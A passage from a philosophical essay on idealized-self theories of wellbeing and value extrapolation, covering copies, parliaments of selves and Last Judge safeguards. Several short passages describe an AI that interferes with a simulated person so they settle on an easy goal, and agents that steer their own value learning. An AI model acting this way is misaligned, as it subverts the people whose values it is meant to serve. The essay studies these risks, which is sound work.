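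The idealized self knows more than either of the others, but nobody can consult it until somebody has chosen its filter. A designer could try a filter and see whether the resulting self approves of it. Suppose the designer models two idealized versions of the altruist, one who hasn't read the novel and one who has. The first still cares about strangers and is relieved that the filter kept him from becoming selfish. The second is an egoist and is glad he read it, because otherwise he would have advised the actual man to go on sacrificing himself. The designer then models two versions of the sect member. The sheltered one thanks the elders for protecting her, and the one who read the memoir can't believe she once asked for protection. All four approve of what the designer did to them, so the designer can't use their approval to choose between the filters.

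Procedures like these are self-ratifying, since the selves they produce approve of them. Carlsmith thinks this kind of approval is "too cheap". Someone who brainwashed him into caring only about making paperclips could probably also make him believe that the brainwashing had shown him the truth. Checking whether the idealized self approves can still rule out some procedures. For example, an idealized self would probably disown the process if it discovered that its designer had chosen its reading in order to sell insurance. But approval is very weak evidence that a procedure is good.

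More checking doesn't remove the problem of choosing what the idealized self learns. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, and taking a step only if ten more copies would endorse it after thinking about it for another thousand. He can't find a reason to stop there rather than at a hundred copies or a billion years. The copies who do the checking must also have read some books and not others.

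### Climbing from the foothills

Yudkowsky tries to avoid the circularity by asking the questions in a particular order. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is supposed to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so it takes into account only the parts of a person that the person would want included. The machine therefore checks whether Fred wants a certain desire included before it works out what his extrapolated volition would choose. The extrapolation may likewise leave out some of the ways ideas spread between people as not worth modelling.

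This would still be circular if the Fred who answered the first question were the finished, idealized Fred. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the made-up word "flongy". Nobody can ask what definition of "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier, because without a definition there is no way to tell who the flongier person would be. But a person can ask what they would mean by "wisdom" if they knew more and thought faster. That gives them a slightly wiser self, who can say what wisdom means to it, and so on until the answer stops changing. The extrapolation has to start from "the foothills of your current self" and can't depend on the judgment of the idealized self it is trying to reach.

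This has an advantage for the sect member, who has barred criticism of her own sect but doesn't object to a history of another. Suppose her idealized self first reads about a sect in another country, whose leader told his followers to avoid critics and spent their savings on racehorses. The designer then asks her whether she still wants to avoid criticism. She might say no, and nobody would have overruled her. The altruist's idealized self might read the same history, notice that he has been using the same rule as the sect's leader, and decide to read the novel together with one about a child whom the doctor saved.

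But somebody has to define the first step before there is a better-informed self to ask. "Knew more" could mean knowing more chemistry, more history or more about how novels affect people, and the sect member might answer differently after each. Yudkowsky concedes that the designers have to supply a first version that works well enough for the extrapolated person to ask for a better one, and they may spend years improving it.

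The answers can also stop changing in the wrong place, just as a climber in thick fog who walks uphill until every direction leads down may only have reached the top of a small hill. The sect member might settle on one set of answers if she reads about the racehorses first, and on another if she starts with the lives of the saints. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions may lead to different results, each the best by its own standard, and he is content with any of them as long as people end up in a nice place to live. That is sensible if all the results are nice, but the altruist and the egoist he might become would disagree about whether a world of egoists would be nice.

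### Conditions a sober person would accept

Connie Rosati gives the actual person a limited say in how they are idealized. Norlin reports that she argues a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), she turned this into a two-part requirement. First, something can be good for a person only if they would care about it for their actual self under certain idealized conditions. Second, the actual person must be someone who would care about the results of those conditions when sober, calm and aware of the information available to them. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, calls this the most influential alternative to her own account of the connection.

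The second part supports Francis because the actual person, not the idealized self, has to accept the conditions. If he is sober and calm and still doesn't care what a self that knew his test result would want for him, that self's wishes can't determine his good. The second part also helps exclude brainwashing, since most people would not care what they would want after somebody had rewired their brains, however pleased the rewired self might be.

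It doesn't separate the altruist from the sect member, however. Both can be sober, rested and calm, he when he refuses to let an egoist speak for him and she when she refuses to let a deserter speak for her. A defender might reply that the person must also be aware of the available information, which includes the memoir in the town library. But then the sect member has to read the memoir, and the altruist the novel, before either is entitled to decide whether to bar it, and by then the book will already have had whatever effect it was going to have.

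Some of the person's other ideals may help. Rosati objected that full information theories identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such theories can count her ideals among her motives. If the sect member thinks that an honest person faces uncomfortable facts, she already has her own reason to doubt her filter, and a designer who took that reason seriously would not be bringing in an outsider's values. But she may also think that a faithful person doesn't listen to deserters, and counting both ideals as hers doesn't determine which should take priority.

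Hawkins doesn't use an idealized self. She proposes that nothing is good in itself for a person at a given time unless they respond positively to it then, or would if they were aware of it. No one has to choose a filter to apply this requirement. Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, finds it draining and sees no value in it. It is hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia as she is now. But Hawkins doesn't require people to be attracted in advance to a life that would be good for them, especially when reaching it would change them greatly. The sect member might respond warmly to life on the farm if she stays and to life in the town if she leaves. Both lives would then meet the requirement, so Hawkins needs another way to compare them.

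### Accepting more than one answer

Perhaps nobody has to pick a single filter. Carlsmith suggests that a person's many possible idealized selves may agree about a lot, even if they never agree about everything. Hardly any of his own idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be confident that doing either would be a mistake.

Both of the altruist's idealized selves would want him to treat his high blood pressure, repair his roof and stay on good terms with his brother. If they are the only two selves worth consulting, he can act on that advice without deciding whether his idealized self should read the novel. But they disagree about how much of his salary he should give away, which is what he wanted to know. Somebody also has to decide which selves are worth consulting. If the group includes every self that some procedure could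 produce, it includes brainwashed ones, and the selves may no longer agree.

One might argue that the altruist should let his idealized self learn everything anyway, as a bet. If all good ways of reflecting lead to the same values, he will find them. If they don't, no outcome is better than any other, so he has lost nothing. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that this is reasonable only for people who don't yet know what they care about, and the altruist does know. If reflection could lead almost anywhere and happens to make him an egoist, he will have lost something that matters to him now for values with no better claim.

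### Discarding a faulty instrument

On the evidential reading, choosing a filter is more like deciding which measurements to trust. A surveyor who throws out compass readings taken beside an iron bridge doesn't change where north is. She may be wrong about whether the bridge affected the compass, but she doesn't need any authority over where north is to make that judgement. If there is an independent fact about what is good for the altruist, his filter is a similar judgement about when his mind works properly. The authority argument then loses much of its force, because leaving out a misleading reading can make the final estimate better. Enoch's challenge also has an easy answer here, since his watch example requires an independent truth.

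The sect member can defend her own filter the same way. She thinks hearing critics damages her judgement, as the bridge damages the compass. But on this reading she can be wrong about that, even if she is sincere and every later version of her agrees.

The surveyor can check her judgement by walking away from the bridge. Courts can sometimes check their rules of evidence too, as when DNA later shows that a jury convicted the wrong man. With values, the best substitute for such a check may be to borrow standards from subjects where people can check their answers. Physicists who refused to read their critics would make more mistakes, so perhaps people who refuse to read theirs also make more mistakes about how to live. Carlsmith asks why anyone should follow such standards in ethics if it has no truth for them to track. That is a good objection on the constitutive reading, but on the evidential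 reading there is a truth to track, so borrowing the standards makes sense. They count against the sect member's filter and also give the altruist some reason to read the novel and the best replies to it.

Rejecting the constitutive reading would make filters easier to defend, but it requires accepting that something is good for a person regardless of what any version of them wants. Many philosophers adopted the constitutive reading because they could not believe this, and they are unlikely to change their minds just to defend filters.

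### Choosing without a higher judge

Carlsmith ends by giving up the search for a self whose verdict settles the matter, partly because even full information wouldn't relieve a person of having to choose. Suppose the altruist believes that he should do whatever he would do with full information, and then somebody gives him full information. Now he should do whatever he would do in his current situation, and he would do whatever he should do. To get out of this loop, he has to decide something without first finding out what a better version of himself would decide.

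Carlsmith treats a person's possible selves as advisors, whom the person may trust to different degrees. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend was free to reject that self, even if every reasonable way of idealizing him would have produced it. That he would become a Voldemort is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it. Similarly, the altruist can listen to the egoist he might become, learn what he can about the downsides of sacrifice, and decline to follow the egoist.

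This fits how people use such thought experiments. Someone who asks herself how she'll see a quarrel ten years later doesn't usually feel bound by the answer. But it gives up much of what the constitutive reading was supposed to provide. If the idealized self's verdict has authority only if the person accepts it, it can't show that she was wrong to reject it. The sect member can choose never to listen to anyone outside the farm, and Carlsmith could criticize her only by appealing to something else she cares about. He admits that such choices still feel as though they could be terrible mistakes, and says he hasn't worked out how to explain this.

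The altruist at least knows about the novel and can make up his mind. A designer who has to extrapolate the values of millions of people can't wait for each of them to decide, and they have never heard of most of the books that would change them.

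## Can a procedure guard reflection without a fixed list of forbidden facts?

A designer can't write a list of forbidden books for millions of people, and the list would be out of date as soon as an idealized self thought of an argument nobody had written down. Several authors have instead proposed rules for approaching any unfamiliar material. Most of these proposals rely on the difference between being exposed to an argument and knowing only that it exists and how it affects people.

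### Learning about an argument without hearing it

The altruist already knows a lot about the novel he hasn't read. His idealized self could learn much more without opening it, such as how many readers changed within a week, which chapter changed them, and how they treat their children now.

A report can completely replace exposure when the useful fact can be separated from its source, as when the street trader's friend read the book and told her only the weather. A report can also work when someone has checked the content, as mathematicians check the theorems an engineer uses. But as Dai pointed out, moral arguments can't be checked like proofs. If a panel of readers calls the case for egoism sound, the altruist therefore learns mostly what the readers came to believe.

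He could ask for more detail. He can safely hear that the novel is about a doctor who gave too much, since he has heard such stories before. But if the summary also includes the premises, the steps and the replies to his objections, he has heard the argument. The summary may still leave out whatever moves people, which could be the experience of spending three hundred pages in the doctor's company. Reports are better at exposing a bad influence than at passing on a good one. If the novel gives readers a true sense of what people lose through sacrifice, a report can mention this but can't give him that sense. If the novel merely wears readers down, a report could reveal that, for example by showing that it converts just as many people with its chapters shuffled.

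Even a bare report that nine in ten careful readers became egoists can change his mind. If he trusts these readers on other subjects, their conversion is some evidence that they found a good reason, so he should take egoism a little more seriously. How much more depends on whether the novel would have converted them even if its case were bad, which is what he wanted to find out.

### Small steps

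In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested an approach similar to Yudkowsky's climb from the foothills. He would idealize a person in "little baby steps", with the person at each step approving the next. The altruist might first take a quiet year to think, and once rested he could study how persuasion works before deciding about the novel. Because each step is small, no pill or sudden enlargement of the mind can replace him with a stranger all at once. Christiano expects the method to help most with the first few steps, which fix the most obvious problems with a person's situation. Hard questions about which idealization is best remain after that, and he thinks even the simple steps involve value judgements.

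Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify an AI's goal precisely in terms of what a person would conclude after long reflection in a hypothetical setting, with a powerful computer to help. Since the person controls the inquiry, they could set up safeguards before looking at anything risky. Christiano doesn't think this adequately solves the problem of controlling AI, but he says it is the first precisely specified goal he knows of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

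A commenter in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* worries that the AI would have a motive to interfere so that the hypothetical person settles on a goal that is easy to achieve. The person exists only in a calculation, so the AI can't send them a message, but they might try to predict what the AI will do and let the prediction affect their answer. One reply is that the AI can't influence the person if they ignore it. That safeguard would require the person to ignore at least one source, even though the procedure has no list of forbidden facts.

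A series of reasonable steps can also end somewhere absurd. In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a version of himself who wants to be more altruistic. He extends his concern equally to all sentient creatures, then finds that he can't draw a sharp line around sentience, or around life. By the seventh stage he values objects in general and dislikes any of them being destroyed. Armstrong offered the sequence only as an illustration.

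Yudkowsky responded by imagining showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI accepts the example, then asks him to identify the first forbidden step and give a general rule against it. Another commenter, cousin_it, continued the story by having the man admit that he isn't smart enough to answer and ask the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks for a general rule for identifying the safe upgrades.

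One remedy in the same discussion is to make the original self approve every stage, after hearing the later self's case. Another is to let him also reject a step because of what it would eventually lead to. The commenter who proposed this saw that a committed racist would then never change, and suggested limiting the process to two or three steps at first as a compromise. Lukas Gloor objected that the original self should have no vote on the final values until he has gone through all the arguments. His example was an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because women might be next. But going through the arguments exposes the original self to them, so he loses the protection that distance gave him.

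The self who approves a step also has an interest in where it leads. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies artificial agents that learn their values as they develop, and treats a change of values as a series of agents, each setting the values of the next. Such an agent may steer what it learns towards values that suit its present aims. The altruist could do the same by reading a biography of a cheerful nurse just before the novel. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem because it has nothing to gain from steering. Indifference is easier to build into a machine than to ask of the altruist, who would have to choose his books without minding whether he will still care about the people who depend on him.

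### Sending copies ahead

Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience. It isn't much smarter than he is, and he trusts it more for that reason. He then lets the ghost make copies of itself, build institutions and try out changes to its own mind. When one copy tries something that might lead it astray, a crowd of others supervises, supports and questions it. After exploring for as long as they like, the ghosts report back on what they value.

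The explorer is exposed to the dangerous idea, and the other copies receive a report. If the explorer goes wrong, the unchanged copies can refuse to follow. But they have to decide whether to trust its report. Hearing the whole argument may convert them too, but if they refuse to hear it, they may conclude that the explorer was harmed when it had actually discovered something.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests locking many explorers in a secure room, where they follow the risky line of thought and write down a conclusion. The supervisor reads it only if every explorer passes a lie detector test while saying that they met no hazardous idea. This would catch an explorer who had become dishonest, but not a convert to egoism who sincerely believes that the idea did him good. The test can also block harmless conclusions, about 63% of the time if there are a hundred explorers and each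 independently has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking that an idea was hazardous.

Another commenter pointed out that the advice would depend on which council of ghosts was consulted and how. Carlsmith agreed that the ghosts don't remove this difficulty. He would defer to them readily at first, but he expects to lose confidence as they become harder to understand.

### Ten copies, seven converts

Suppose the altruist's idealized self hasn't read the novel, and sends ten copies of itself into separate rooms to read it. A month later, seven come out as egoists and three are still altruists. The egoists all argue that the doctor never really chose her life because she never let herself ask what she wanted.

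Agreement among seven of the ten copies is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the copies share one man's blind spots. If ten calculators have the same faulty chip, their agreement is little better evidence than one calculator's answer. Ten different people would provide better evidence. Keeping the copies in separate rooms rules out only the possibility that they talked one another into egoism.

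The number of converts helps distinguish insight from contagion only if good arguments and bad but catching ones convince copies at different rates. Suppose a good argument would convince each of ten independent copies with a probability of 90%, and a bad but catching one with a probability of 50%. The chance of exactly seven converts is then about 6% if the argument is good and 12% if it is bad. Seven converts would therefore favour contagion by two to one, while nine would favour insight by about forty to one. If the probabilities were reversed, seven converts would favour insight instead.

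The idealized self can't look up these rates, but he can roughly estimate how easily a novel misleads his copies. He could check that a certain herb does nothing for diabetes, then give ten fresh copies an equally gripping novel whose hero cures diabetes with it. If six end up believing the herb works, the seven egoists are weak evidence for egoism. If none do, he has more reason to trust the egoists, though a novel may still mislead people about how to live even if it can't easily mislead them about medicine.

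He can also find out, without reading the novel himself, what separated the three altruists from the seven egoists. Identical copies in identical conditions would presumably have reacted identically, so something must have differed. Perhaps the three stopped halfway through to write down objections while the others read straight on. That would suggest contagion, because a good argument should usually survive a pause for objections. If the three had skipped the chapter that contains the argument, their resistance would be little evidence against it.

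A procedure that takes small steps would use the same ten copies differently. The idealized self asks the seven converts to propose the smallest change they think he would accept, and they suggest that he keep one evening a week for himself. He agrees, because he can't help others much if he is exhausted. The slightly changed self then considers another proposal. Suppose the altruist gives away 30% of his salary, and each new self approves cutting the amount by a tenth. After twenty steps he gives away less than 4%, though none of his selves has agreed to a large change.

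He might also stop after two steps, having learned to look after himself. His approval can't show which of these outcomes would be better, because each self judges the next proposal with values that earlier proposals have already changed. Comparing copies who read under different conditions at least gives the unconverted self some evidence about the argument that doesn't depend on finding it attractive. If I have to choose between the two procedures here, I favour the supervised copies because they provide that evidence.

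### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in their life and along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and trade votes. An unlucky order of learning would affect only some members, and nobody has to live every possible life and then remember them all. Each member will still lack experience of most other lives and may misjudge them, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 think this may not ruin the method, since it only has to be roughly accurate.

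They also worry about how to choose the members. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". If 60% of the candidates are mad, a parliament of nine will have a mad majority about 73% of the time, and a parliament of 101 about 98% of the time, so adding members makes a mad majority more likely. Screening the candidates would help, but somebody would have to decide which of them are mad.

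Mad members might disagree and partly cancel out one another's votes, but members converted by the same argument will vote together. If the ten copies formed a parliament, egoism would win by seven votes to three, whether it had spread through insight or contagion. Trading could protect the minority somewhat. In Bostrom's version of the parliament, which Arbital describes, members can use most of their limited influence on the decisions they care about most, so the three altruists might save the donations by giving way on everything else.

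Bargaining also depends on what happens if the members can't agree. In Bostrom's original proposal, each member then has some chance of becoming dictator. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing how much power this gives to anyone who truly wants to harm the others. Suppose 99 members of a parliament of 100 would create a world worth 1 to each of them, and the last would create one worth −100 to each of the rest. Without a deal, each of the 99 can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to give the last member everything in return for a promise not to hurt them, because that outcome is worth 0 to them. Cederborg's objection concerns a parliament of all humanity, but a single badly corrupted self could threaten a person's other selves in the same way.

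### Distance, warnings and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky's early safeguards limit what an extrapolated self can bring about, regardless of how it acquired its values. Besides distance, he proposed measuring "spread", which is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and "muddle", which is how far it contradicts itself. As any of these increases, a positive demand would lose force faster than a warning. He gives the example of an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. That probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now.

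If the altruist's distant self turns out to be an egoist, this rule would give little weight to its demand that he spend his salary on himself. But the egoist could rephrase the demand as a warning that the altruist will regret giving the money away. Yudkowsky would require less agreement for a verdict that rules out only a small part of the possible future, which partly answers this objection. A warning against one reckless donation would then need less agreement than a warning against ever helping strangers, which rules out far more.

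If spread and muddle were too high, the machine would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. This safeguard is a sensible response to confusion, but it may not detect contagion, because an argument that converted every copy would produce no spread and the result would look like a clear and settled wish.

Yudkowsky demoted the rules about warnings and agreement before he finished the essay. He had come to think they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, because a large improvement would require unrealistic levels of agreement. He still thought the rules might suit a world that people had chosen to live in.

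He also considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The programmers would then learn only that the outcome had failed, so they couldn't keep adjusting the extrapolation until they liked the result.

The judge could reject a good future because it is strange. Arbital's example is ancient Greeks who see the outcome of their own extrapolation and are horrified that it has no glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and doubts that he could correctly answer ten of the questions a judge might face. He leaves open whether a judge is necessary. His general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do.

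A further proposal on Arbital replaces the human judge with an extrapolated one. The machine first extrapolates everyone. It then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, and these extrapolated contributors can only accept or reject the first result. If they reject it, the machine tries again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If they reject that version too, the machine shuts down. Extrapolated judges should be harder to shock than the Greeks. But a corrupting argument that persuaded everyone in the first extrapolation might also persuade the contributors in the second, and they would then approve the result.

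A human judge who has never heard the argument doesn't share that weakness until he inspects the simulated future. Arbital warns that this future could contain things that take over the mind of anyone who looks at it. The yes-or-no rule would stop a corrupted judge from passing the argument on, but it wouldn't stop him from wrongly saying yes. If he worked from a written summary instead, the summary's writer would decide what he had a chance to object to.
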